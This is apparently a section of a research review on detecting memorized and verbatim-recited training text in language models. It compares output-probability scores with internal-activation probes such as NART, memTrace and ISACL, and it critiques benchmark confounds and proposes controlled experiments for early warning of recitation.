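Excess likelihood may be the best signal for Recollect. Pythia 70M completes 55% as many templates as Pythia 12B, 23% as many Recite passages, and only 7% as many Recollect passages. If the small model served as the reference, the two models would often agree on templates, leaving little excess, while many Recollect passages would show a large excess. Recite passages, which are heavily copied, would fall in between. This prediction is based on counts of whole passages and still needs to be tested on individual tokens.

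A mixed test set can hide a detector's failure on the smaller classes. Suppose a detector catches 98% of Recite passages, all Reconstruct passages and only 20% of Recollect passages, which have few copies and no template. It would still catch about 88% of a random sample of the passages Pythia 12B memorized.

### Should guessed text count as recitation?

Templates cause false alarms partly because the usual labels separate sequences that the model may process in the same way. Pythia probably completes the training sequence "181 182 183 184" and an unseen number sequence using the same heads and with similar confidence. An extraction test counts only the first as memorized, so flagging the second is a false alarm. A detector that reads only the model's activations has no basis for treating them differently.

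Excluding pure number sequences and repetitions makes sense because reproducing one is not evidence of what was in the training data. The conformal test of Cooper and colleagues, which calibrates how high an extraction score must be to support a claim of memorization, follows the same principle. If a model completes unseen passages of a certain kind as well as those from its training data, completing them is not evidence of memorization.

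Excluding all Guess passages would go too far. The ROUGE rule requires only half of the suffix to overlap with the prefix, and the rest may come from memory. In a cumulative nursery rhyme such as "The House That Jack Built", each verse repeats the one before and adds a new line. A model can copy the repeated lines from the context, but the new line has to come from memory. Likewise, the word "Issachar" in the list of tribes doesn't follow from the words before it. Excluding such passages would remove the memorized words along with the copied ones, and in a song with a long chorus, the memorized words may be the part that matters for copyright.

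Labelling individual tokens avoids this problem. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) masks hard-to-guess words in book passages, such as character names or words with a low probability under a reference model. It counts a passage as memorized only if the target model restores at least two of them. Pure templates contain few such words, so they would rarely qualify, but a nursery rhyme still could. A probe trained on such labels would learn to respond to a hard-to-guess name like "Issachar" but not to a predictable phrase like "twelve thousand".

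### Partly memorized passages

So far, a passage has counted as memorized only if the model reproduces the whole suffix. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) uses a graded measure called k/n-correction. For a suffix of n tokens, k is the number of positions where the correct token isn't the model's top choice, given the correct tokens before it. In the paper's example, the training data contains "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given everything up to "456", the model continues with "666". But if someone corrects the first digit to 7, the model finishes with "89". The suffix has one error in three tokens, so k is 1 and n is 3.

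An extraction test gives the same result for this ID as for a number the model has never seen, even though the model needs only one correction to produce the ID. An error on the first token ruins the rest of an ordinary completion, while an error at the end leaves nearly all of it intact, but k is the same in both cases because it depends only on the number of errors.

Chen and Shokri measured k for the last ten tokens of 1,000 training passages from each of seven parts of the Pile. In Pythia 6.9B, k was 0 for 10.5% of the passages, 1 or 2 for 18.7%, and 3 to 6 for 58%. The average k was about 3 for code and mathematics and about 5 for the other sources. Larger models had lower values.

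Chen and Shokri call all passages with a k above 0 partially memorized and conclude that extraction research has left about 90% of such data unexplored. That figure is much too high as an estimate of memorization, because it includes passages with a k of 10, where the model's top choice is wrong at every position. Any good language model also predicts many tokens of unseen text correctly. Even the very small Pythia 70M got 35% of the tokens right in Rupa and Andy's poorly predicted control documents, which corresponds to a k of 6.5 out of ten.

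Estimating how much of the 90% is due to memorization would require the distribution of k for unseen passages from the same sources. The benchmark that Chen and Shokri used includes such passages, but their main results cover only the training data.

Still, k could be a useful label for detectors, although it mixes memorization with confidence, as Slonski's graded labels do. A better target might be the difference between the k of the model under study and the k of a reference model that never saw the text. If the model under study makes six errors on a passage and the reference model makes seven, there is little sign of memorization. If the model under study makes only one error and the reference model still makes seven, the evidence of memorization is strong, even though the passage fails the extraction test.

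### Near-verbatim output

A related weakness of the extraction test is that it looks at only one continuation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measure how likely a model is to produce anything close to the original. They define closeness by edit distance, the number of tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The near-verbatim risk is the total probability of all continuations within a chosen distance ε:

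risk = Σ P(continuation | prefix), summed over all continuations with at most ε edits

Adding up the probabilities of every such continuation is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token suffix, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens. Sampling works but may need about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers therefore use a beam search, which extends a few of the most likely continuations one token at a time. Adding the probabilities of the close matches it finds gives a lower bound on the risk and takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

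For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the most likely continuation from Llama 1 13B differs slightly from the book, so the passage fails the usual test, which requires an exact match. But sampling from the model produces the exact text with a probability of 14.3%, and either the exact text or one of two slightly altered versions with a probability of at least 35.8%. For some other passages, the exact text had no chance of appearing, while near-verbatim versions had a probability above 85%. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, allowing small edits raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

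If a probe were evaluated on labels from the usual test, a correct warning about the *Gatsby* passage would count as a false alarm. Some of the false alarms in Dentan and colleagues' results may be of this kind.

### How probes respond to changed wording

There is little evidence on altered text, and the results are mixed. Slonski's probe still recognised speeches with a full stop after every word, while Makhija and colleagues' membership classifier rejected most training passages after some of the words were changed. These results don't contradict each other, because the detectors have different targets, but they show that a detector may not tolerate small edits.

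Rupa and Andy's test doesn't settle the question, because the paraphrases their probe learns to reject change most of the text and often reverse its meaning. A licence with two altered words falls between these paraphrases and the original, and it isn't known whether the probe would reject it.

Cooper and colleagues' beam search could provide the missing test material. For each memorized passage, it produces a set of close versions and the probability that the model will write them. One could run a probe on each version and plot its score against the number of edits. If the score fell sharply after one changed word, the probe would miss much of the near-verbatim text that models produce. A token-level probe's score might instead dip at the changed word and recover once the text returns to the original.

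## Internal signals against output probabilities

To detect recitation from hidden states or attention weights, someone has to run the model with access to its internals, collect labelled text and train a classifier. A score based on output probabilities takes much less effort, because the model computes the probabilities anyway and the simplest scores need no training. An internal detector is worth the extra work only if it catches recitation that these scores miss.

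### Five output scores

Suppose a model reads "The ferry leaves at dawn." and gives the five tokens after "The" these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| leaves | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| at | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| dawn | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| . | 0.5 | −0.69 |

**Average loss** is the mean of the negative log-probabilities:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | preceding tokens)

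For the ferry sentence, L is 9.21/5, or 1.84 nats. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text.

**The zlib score** tries to correct for easy text. It divides the loss by the length of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

zlib score = L / compressed length in bytes

The sentence compresses to 33 bytes, so its score is 0.056. The invented story about herons repeats itself, so it has a low loss but also compresses to few bytes. Dividing the loss by that small number raises the story's score, which makes it look less like memorized text.

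**Min-K%** averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens. With K at 20, it uses one of the five tokens, "ferry", and the score is −3.91. The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, even if the rest is easy to predict.

**Min-K%++** first allows for how uncertain the model was at each position:

z_t = ( log p(x_t | preceding tokens) − μ_t ) / σ_t

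Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own prediction. Suppose the model gave "noon" a probability of 0.8, and "dawn" and "midnight" 0.1 each. Then μ_t is −0.64 and σ_t is 0.83. If the text used "dawn", it scores −2.0, because the model gave "noon" a much higher probability. After "The", hundreds of words are possible. If μ_t is −4.5 and σ_t is 1.5 there, "ferry" scores +0.4, because its log-probability is above the mean. The average of the lowest K% of these scores would probably include "dawn" and leave out "ferry".

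**The reference ratio** compares the model with a second one:

R = (1/n) Σ [ log p_target(x_t) − log p_ref(x_t) ]

R is the target's excess log-likelihood over the reference, averaged over the tokens in the text. If the target gives a five-token sentence a joint probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives it 0.00001, the sentence is ten times as likely under the target, and R is 0.46 nats per token.

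### What the outputs leave out

In principle, a detector with full access to the model can always match one that reads only the outputs. The next-token probabilities depend only on the final hidden state h:

p = softmax( W · Norm(h) )

A language model computes its output probabilities p from its final hidden state h as p = softmax(W · Norm(h)), where W is the unembedding matrix. For any detector D that reads p, a detector that reads h can therefore compute p and give the same answer as D. The best possible internal detector is thus at least as good as the best possible output detector, and it can be better only if computing p from h discards information useful for detecting recitation.

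How much information output probabilities discard depends on which of them the detector uses. Average loss uses only one per position, the probability of the token that actually occurs. The full list contains far more information. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while a hidden state in Pythia 1B has 2,048 numbers, so one could normally recover the normalised final hidden state from the full list by solving linear equations. An internal detector can therefore gain little over a detector that uses the full list, except from earlier layers, attention weights and MLP neurons.

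The guarantee applies to the best possible detector, and a trained one may fall well short of it. If a classifier reads more numbers per text than it has training texts, it can usually fit the training labels perfectly with a meaningless rule. A rule that works on one kind of text can also fail on another. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three trained membership detectors on OLMo 2 models. The best one, which uses output probabilities, averaged an AUC of 0.68 when its training data included the kind of text in the test, and 0.61 when it didn't.

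### A detector that reads every layer

*Was My Data Used for Training?* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) reports some of the highest scores for an internal method. Its detector, NART (Neural Activations Reveal Training), classifies a text as in or out of the training data.

The researchers collected 6,000 texts each from Wikipedia, news sites and arXiv, all published after the models' training cutoffs, and named the collections WikiTection, NewsTection and ArXivTection. They fine-tuned each model on a random part of a collection for three or four passes. The texts in that part were the members, and the rest were the non-members. The random split avoids a difference in date or topic between the groups. A classifier that used only word counts had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51, so word counts were almost no help in telling the groups apart.

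NART splits each text into chunks of 128 tokens and puts each chunk into a prompt that asks the model to continue or analyse it. It records the last token's activations in every layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 activations each, which makes 307,200 per chunk. Two other versions replace these activations with summary statistics or histograms for each layer and perform about equally well.

A neural network then learns to map these activations to points, so that members lie close to other members. It trains on triplets consisting of an anchor, a positive example from the same group and a negative example from the other group:

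loss = max( d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α, 0 )

The margin α is 1. If the positive example is at distance 0.4 and the negative one at 1.1, the loss is 0.3, so training continues to push the two examples apart. A new chunk gets the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples, and a vote among a text's chunks determines the text's label.

On WikiTection, AUCs for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B ranged from 0.981 to 0.998. Tan and colleagues compared four of these models with other methods:

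| Method on WikiTection | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Zlib score | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.511 |
| Min-K% | 0.694 | 0.717 | 0.684 | 0.701 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| NART | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

Tan and colleagues also tested altered wording by having GPT-4o paraphrase the members and non-members. The AUC stayed between 0.953 and 0.997 across four models and all three collections, which they attribute to activations that reflect meaning instead of exact wording. This is an advantage for auditing training data but a serious drawback for detecting recitation, because a recitation detector should not flag a paraphrase of a licence.

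Token position mattered more than text length. On arXiv papers, the AUC rose with the number of tokens and levelled off at around 128. On WikiTection with GPT-2 XL, the activations of the last token gave 0.992, compared with 0.616 for a token in the middle of the input and 0.528 for the first. The low score for the first token is reassuring, because the model has processed only that token at that point.

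NART's performance also depended on the kind of text it was trained on. After training on Wikipedia and arXiv texts, its AUC on news fell to between 0.712 and 0.889, and with GPT-2 XL it detected only 20.6% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Mislabelled training examples also lowered the AUC. With Mistral 7B on WikiTection, it fell to 0.939 with 5% wrong labels and to 0.768 with 20%. Labels from extraction tests, which don't always give the same result twice, could easily contain that much noise.

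### Doubts about the near-perfect scores

One of NART's results is hard to explain. With Llama 3 8B, the activations of the first layer alone gave an AUC of 0.993 on WikiTection and 0.989 on ArXivTection, but 0.507 on NewsTection. The first layer has only one attention step to combine the words of a text, so it is surprising that detection from its activations is almost perfect for Wikipedia articles and about chance for news. Some signal there is possible, since fine-tuning changes the first layer too.

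Running the same procedure on the original model, before any fine-tuning, would be a simple and useful control. None of the texts would be members, so the AUC should fall to 0.5. If it stayed high, the detector would be using some difference in the texts or the prompts that word counts don't capture. Tan and colleagues don't report this test.

The comparison with the linear probe also looks uneven. On ArXivTection with Llama 3 8B, the probe reached 0.791, while a plain logistic regression on NART's activations reached 0.946 with only 200 training texts. Both are linear classifiers, so much of the difference must come from which activations they use and how the researchers prepared them, and little from NART's more elaborate network.

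The small test set also makes figures for very low false-positive rates uncertain. The main experiments used a quarter of 2,000 texts for testing, including about 250 non-members. A false-positive rate of 1% then corresponds to two or three texts, and a single outlier among the non-members can move the threshold.

NART performed worse on ordinary pretrained models, which saw most texts only once. On Pythia 12B, it had an AUC of 0.923 on texts from the Pile and detected 18.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. These results are still far above what output scores usually achieve on such data, though Tan and colleagues report no output scores for this test.

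### Date, topic and wording

WikiMIA isn't the only dataset in which the wording gives many members away. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on word counts alone and then looked at which words it relied on:

| Dataset | AUC from word counts | Telling words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens | 0.988 | Years such as 2014 and 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.937 | "didn", "wasn", "hadn" |
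| Project Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | "ebook", "online", "http" |
| Project Gutenberg, first and last tenth removed | 0.889 | Old spellings such as "mediæval" |
| arXiv papers | 0.690 | Years, mostly in citations |
| arXiv abstracts | 0.596 | "training", "github" |

Members and non-members often differ in mundane ways. WikiMIA's members are articles about events before 2017, and its non-members are about events after 2022, so a year in the text is almost enough to tell them apart. In BookMIA, the two groups differ in how contractions are formatted. The Gutenberg books in both groups had similar publication dates, but the project's standard notices had changed over time. After the researchers cut the beginnings and ends of the books, old spellings and offensive words still showed which group many of them belonged to.

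*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* reports that a rule based only on the latest date in a WikiMIA text identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack on the model. For BookMIA, the researchers also made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, so that a classifier couldn't rely on characters' names. A classifier based on word counts still reached an AUC of 80.3%.

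Even careful filtering can create a difference between members and non-members. MIMIR takes members from the Pile's training data and non-members from its test data, which were split at random. Many test documents overlap heavily with the training data, so MIMIR filters them out. A moderate version drops non-members that share more than 80% of their 13-token runs with the training data, and a strict version drops those that share more than 20% of their 7-token runs.

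| Source | Random split of the Pile | MIMIR, moderate | MIMIR, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| PubMed | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |
| Pile CC (web pages) | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 |

These AUCs are again from Meeus and colleagues and are based on word counts. Most code on GitHub resembles other code, so a filter that removes overlapping files leaves mainly unusual ones. A classifier can then recognise non-members by how unusual they are.

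### The published margins

With these baselines, the results of internal methods look quite different from one dataset to another. The best output score here is the highest of the untrained ones in the same study:

| Method, model and data | Best output score | Internal method | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| memTrace, Pythia 1B, Wikipedia in MIMIR | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| memTrace, Pythia 1B, GitHub in MIMIR | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
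| memTrace, Pythia 1B, WikiMIA | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| AttenMIA, Pythia 6.9B, WikiMIA with 128 tokens | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| NART, Llama 3 8B, WikiTection | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

On WikiMIA's 128-token texts, word counts beat AttenMIA on all five models that Zaree and colleagues tested.

AttenMIA's results on MIMIR need similar caution. Its six AUCs on the sources in Meeus and colleagues' table rank in nearly the same order as the word-count scores on the strict version, with code and mathematics highest and Wikipedia and web pages lowest. Plain perplexity also did much better in Zaree and colleagues' tests than it does on the moderate version. If they used a strict version, differences in wording may explain much of their scores.

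memTrace's result on Wikipedia is much stronger. Makhija and colleagues used the moderate version of MIMIR, where word counts are close to useless for Wikipedia and PubMed. Their largest margins are on these sources, and their smallest one in MIMIR is on GitHub, where wording helps most. A detector that merely exploited differences in vocabulary should show the opposite pattern.

Makhija and colleagues also repeated the GitHub test with non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-token runs with the training data. The AUC for Pythia 1B rose from 0.73 to 0.84. They conclude that heavy overlap makes members harder to detect. But the filter may also have made the non-members more unusual, as it did in Meeus and colleagues' analysis, so the increase is weak evidence about the model.

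### Does training explain the difference?

AttenMIA and NART include no comparison with a trained method that reads only the outputs. memTrace was compared with MIA-Tuner and another method that fine-tunes the model, both of which were near chance on Wikipedia and PubMed. But nearly a third of memTrace's features measure the confidence of predictions, some at the last layer, so its margin could come from internal information or from better use of the outputs.

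Shi and colleagues' results suggest how much training alone can add. The untrained version of their best trained method reached 0.65, and training on labelled examples of the same kind of text raised this to 0.68. Larger training sets added another 0.04 to 0.06. A similar gain would explain only a small part of memTrace's lead on Wikipedia. On WikiMIA, however, training can add a great deal because there is so much to learn from the wording.

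For a fair test, an internal detector should be compared with a classifier of the same type, trained on the same texts, that receives the full output probabilities at every position. It should also be compared with a classifier that receives only the text. If the internal detector beats both, neither the labels nor the wording of the texts can explain its advantage.

### Output scores on matched texts

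Researchers have found two good ways to match members and non-members in pretrained models. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of the training data. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the documents seen before and after a given step come from the same distribution. The paper uses Pythia models at step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass through a deduplicated Pile, and treats earlier documents as members and later ones as non-members.

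Four text-only classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split, near chance, as they should be. Six membership attacks, including average loss, the zlib score, Min-K% and Min-K%++, were tested on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. Wang and colleagues mention that attacks which train many reference models have succeeded on pretraining data, but they lacked the resources to test such attacks.

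Shi and colleagues instead search for members that resemble the non-members. For nine kinds of text, they match the two groups in vocabulary, length and, where possible, date and quality. They also discard non-members that share 20% or more of their 13-token runs with the training data. Word counts then distinguish the two groups no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.50.

The zlib score was the best of 15 untrained methods, with an average AUC of 0.68. Average loss reached 0.65 and Min-K%++ only 0.56. Problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets raised even these modest averages considerably. The eight most effective methods averaged 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. The number of copies doesn't explain this difference, since web pages with nine copies each were harder to detect than a set of mathematics solutions with an average of 1.5.

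Shi and colleagues also built a version without the matching, using the same non-members. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for average loss and fell by 0.31 for the zlib score. A poorly matched benchmark can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods as well as inflate their scores.

### Internal methods under the same controls

Neither of these benchmarks includes a detector that reads hidden states or attention, so their results don't contradict memTrace or NART. They show that common output scores detect little on matched data, and internal methods could still do better.

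The evidence for internal signals is mixed. The best support comes from memTrace's scores on Wikipedia and PubMed and NART's score on the Pile, because word counts are nearly useless on those datasets. But Braun's probes gave no reliable signal even for test questions with 50 copies in the training data, which should be easier to detect than a Wikipedia article the model has seen once or twice. The methods differ, though, and Braun's statistic can miss some signals.

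Wang and colleagues' split could resolve this, since Pythia's checkpoints and training order are public. One could train memTrace or NART on the model at step 97,000 and repeat the procedure on a checkpoint from the end of the first pass. By then the model has seen both groups, so most of the signal should disappear. If the AUC stayed the same, the detector would be responding to differences between the two groups of texts.

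### Why recitation is a different contest

Even if internal signals beat output probabilities at membership inference, they may not be better at detecting recitation. Output scores identify ordinary training texts poorly because the model has barely memorized them, so an internal detector has plenty of room to do better. During recitation, output probabilities are already a strong signal because the model usually assigns high probability to each recited word.

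Suppose a detector averages the log-probability of the last 20 tokens. The average might be −0.03 on a recited licence and −1.2 on new prose. Any threshold between those values separates the two, and no probe could do better on that test. In Haviv and colleagues' experiment with idioms in GPT-2 large, tracking the probability through all the layers provided almost no information beyond the final probability.

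The same threshold fails on text that the model predicts confidently but hasn't memorized, since a paragraph copied from the prompt might also average −0.03. It also misses recited passages to which the model assigns lower probability. Internal signals could help in both cases. Slonski's probe did detect some memorized speeches that the model predicted less confidently, but Slonski didn't train an output-only classifier for comparison.

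Zaree and colleagues come somewhat closer to detecting recitation. They used AttenMIA to pick out memorized passages from model-generated text, and report more successful extraction than with earlier methods. However, the task was still to rank passages after the model had finished generating them.

Generated text also requires different controls. When a model always picks its most likely token, its output tends to have high probability even when the text is new. If the positive examples are recited output and the negative ones are human prose, a classifier can succeed by recognising generated text rather than recitation. The negative examples should be new text from the same model, generated with the same sampling settings.

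### An experiment that would settle it

Wei and colleagues' pairs of models, trained with and without planted text, would be a good starting point. An experimenter would prompt the model trained with planted text in many ways, save its output, and label each token as recited if it belongs to a long enough match with a planted passage. The labels would not depend on the model's confidence or on any probe.

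The test set would need negative examples that the model predicts as confidently as the recited text. These could include passages copied from the prompt, number sequences absent from the training data, recalled facts, and newly written notices in the style of a licence. For every recited token with a probability of 0.97, for example, the set would contain a non-recited token with about the same probability. It should also contain recited passages to which the model assigned lower probabilities.

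Four classifiers of the same type would then train on the same examples. One would receive only the text, one the full output probabilities over the last 20 or so tokens, one the internal activations, and one both the outputs and the activations. A second version of the output classifier should also receive a reference model's probabilities, which were decisive in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

All tokens from a passage and its variants would have to go in the same set, either training or test. Some kinds of text, such as poems, should appear only in the test set. Because recitation is rare in normal use, the test set also needs many negatives. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is impossible to measure with 250 negatives, but would produce about 100 false alarms in 100,000.

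The activations would be useful if adding them to the outputs caught clearly more recited passages at the same false-positive rate. The experimenter could then run the same saved text through the model that never saw the planted passages and retrain the classifiers on its activations. If the advantage remained, it would have to come from the text, because that model could not have memorized the passages.

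## Warning before and during generation

A detector can raise an alarm after the model has read the prompt, while the model is writing the first recited words, or once a draft is complete. An alarm after the prompt can prevent all of the copying, but the detector has to predict text the model hasn't written yet. If the alarm comes during the first recited words, a chat service that displays words as the model writes them will show a few copied words unless it holds back the most recent ones. With a complete draft, the detector can compare every word with a known source, but such a service will already have displayed the text.

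The benefit of an early alarm depends on how long the recitation would continue. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B, given only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, generated hundreds of pages of the novel near-verbatim. Even an alarm 50 tokens after that sentence would prevent almost all of the copying.

### Predicting recitation from the prompt

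Before it writes anything, a model computes hidden states for every token of the prompt, a stage known as **prefill**. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ISACL*, tested whether a classifier can predict recitation from these states. They built it as follows:

1. Give the model an excerpt from a well-known novel with an instruction to continue it, and save the average of the last layer's hidden states over all the prompt's tokens.
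2. Let the model write a continuation and score its overlap with the book's real continuation, using ROUGE-L.
3. Label the excerpts with the highest scores as leaks and those with the lowest as safe, and discard the ones in between.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the label from the saved average.

After training, the classifier needs only the hidden states of the prompt. A second version also receives an embedding of the book's real continuation, which it retrieves from a database. For comparison, the researchers asked the language model whether its next sentence was likely to resemble an existing literary work.

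The table gives the accuracy when the leaks and the safe excerpts are each 10%, 20% or 30% of the collection. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30%, with retrieved text | 30%, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 78% | 74% | 77% | 50% |
| Llama 2 13B | 92% | 82% | 79% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 98% | 80% | 71% | 78% | 51% |
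| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 92% | 84% | 79% | 85% | 53% |

The perfect score in the first column comes from a test that leaves out 80% of the excerpts, including all the doubtful ones. Accuracy falls as the test includes more excerpts, and a detector in practical use would have to judge every prompt. The paper highlights a range of 91.88% to 95.05%, which applies only to the 70-billion-parameter model.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the method takes 0.13 seconds to make a prediction, while generating the continuation and comparing it with the book takes 1.68 seconds.

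Both groups consist of excerpts from novels, so the classifier can't succeed by telling fiction from other text. But the researchers split the excerpts into training and test sets at random, so the same novel can appear in both. Models recite some novels far more readily than others. If most of the leaks come from a few books, a classifier that recognises their characters and style will do well without using any sign of recitation. The list of 20 titles also includes both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the American and British editions of one book.

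One of the paper's comparisons makes this explanation more plausible. With Llama 3.1 70B and the 30% split, the classifier was 93% accurate using the average hidden state over all the prompt's tokens, but only 63% accurate using the last token's hidden state. The model computes its first new word from the last token's hidden state in the last layer. The average covers the whole excerpt, so it should be better for identifying the book. Testing the classifier on novels absent from its training set would show how much of its accuracy depends on identifying the book.

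Asking a model about its own next sentence is also a weak baseline. The average loss on the prompt would be a stronger one, and it requires almost no extra computation during prefill. A model that predicts an excerpt unusually well has probably memorized the surrounding pages too.

Zhang and colleagues also collected excerpts from books published in 2025, after the model's training data ended. More than 90% of the continuations had a ROUGE-L score below 0.15, and none exceeded 0.20, which confirms that high overlap in the main test reflects memorization. The paper does not report a false alarm rate on the new books, although they would have been ideal for measuring one because every alarm on them would be wrong. On a separate task about copying characters and plot events instead of wording, the classifier's accuracy without retrieved text was between 47% and 53%, about chance.

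### What the prompt cannot reveal

When a model samples its output, a detector that reads only the prompt's hidden states can at best estimate the probability of recitation. Those states depend only on the prompt, so they are the same whether or not memorized text appears later. For example, if a user asks for a long guide to publishing software, one draft may include the MIT licence after 600 tokens and another may not. ISACL avoids this problem because its test covers only text that directly follows the excerpt.

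A detector could repeat its reading of the hidden state every 20 tokens or so, treating everything written so far as a new prompt. It would need training on such prompts, though, because a hidden state averaged over 600 tokens of ordinary advice may hardly change when the first ten words of a licence appear.

Another way to handle late recitation is to let the prompt set the initial level of caution and adjust it as the text develops. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do this with output probabilities alone. They run the main model alongside a small one trained only on openly licensed text, which they call the safe model. For each token in the prompt, they compute the excess likelihood, with the safe model as the reference. The average of the *n* largest positive values is the **prefix debt**:

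debt = (1/n) Σ max( log p_main(x_i) − log p_safe(x_i), 0 ), over the n largest values

During generation, the method mixes the two models' predictions. A budget limits how far the mixture may depart from the safe model. The budget grows by a fixed amount *k* with every token, and the debt comes off at the start:

budget at token t = max( 0, t·k − amount already spent − debt )

If the debt is 3 and *k* is 0.5, the budget is zero for the first six tokens, so the safe model alone determines them. Unused budget carries over, so later tokens can follow the main model more closely.

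He and colleagues report that the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the main model and the safe one on excerpts from 16 novels. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model running alongside Llama 3.1 70B, generation took about 1.1 times as long. They also suggest that the divergence between the two models at each step indicates when the text has entered a risky passage. An internal detector would also have to compete with that signal, at least where a suitable safe model exists.

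### How far ahead one hidden state reaches

Early warning would be easier if a hidden state already contained the words to come. In *Future Lens*, an early study of this question, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They took the hidden state of one token, inserted it into an unrelated prompt in place of the last token's hidden state at the same layer, and let the model continue. For example, the hidden state of "in" from "Madison Square Garden is located in" should make the model write "New York" even though the new prompt never mentions the building. They trained the new prompt to bring out as much information from the hidden state as possible.

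At the best layers, the method predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a simple table of which word usually follows which. Middle layers worked best for these later tokens, while the last layer worked best for the next token.

The figure overstates what the hidden state reveals by itself, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens when testing the later ones. For example, the model was given "New" before it had to predict "York". Linear probes that received only the hidden state scored between 17% and 29% on most types of token at the layer where the trained prompt did best.

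The method predicted the token after next correctly 26% of the time when the model's confidence in the next token was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. It should therefore work relatively well on recited text, but also on any other predictable text, including the invented story about herons.

The experiments in *Future Lens* predict up to three tokens past the next one. This would give a detector a few words of warning, enough to hold back the start of a phrase but not to detect a licence hundreds of tokens ahead. ISACL estimates whether the coming words are likely to match a source without predicting the words themselves, so the short range in *Future Lens* doesn't contradict ISACL's results.

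### Entropy where recitation begins

A sudden change in the model's uncertainty might mark the first recited token. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) gave Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters the first 32 tokens of training passages. They averaged the entropy of the predictions at each position over 10,000 passages. At the first generated token, entropy fell when the model went on to reproduce the passage and rose sharply when it didn't. The fall was smaller in larger models, while the rise stayed about the same.

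Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, seem to report the opposite. They compared the average entropy over the five tokens just before a memorized passage in the output with the average over the first five tokens of outputs that contained no memorized passage. The average before memorized passages was higher, at 6.64 bits versus 6.10 in one setting and 7.21 versus 3.81 in another. An entropy of 7.21 bits equals a choice among about 148 equally likely tokens, and 3.81 bits a choice among about 14.

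The two studies measured different tokens. In the Pythia experiments, the prompt was the opening of the memorized passage, so the model was already following it. Ko and colleagues studied outputs in which the model moved from other text into a memorized passage. Entropy is high just before such a move because many continuations are possible, and it falls once a few words of the passage make the next word nearly certain, which is consistent with both findings. For example, a new paragraph might begin with hundreds of different words, but after "Permission is hereby" the next word is almost certainly "granted".

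The evidence that entropy rises before recitation is weaker than the evidence that it then falls. Ko and colleagues compared tokens from any point in the output with tokens from the beginning, and entropy may differ between these positions whether or not recitation follows. The difference was also small in the first setting. Memorized text can appear without a preceding spike, contrary to what they suggest. For example, a model that continues *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence assigns by far the highest probability to the correct next word throughout.

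High entropy is a poor warning sign by itself because it occurs wherever many continuations are plausible. A drop in entropy that lasts for many tokens is more informative, but counting and copying from the prompt also cause such drops.

### Reading the signal token by token

Slonski's probe scores every token, so it could in principle raise an alarm soon after recitation starts. How soon depends on how quickly the score rises when a model moves from its own text into a memorized passage. Slonski reported averages over the opening of each speech, which don't show this.

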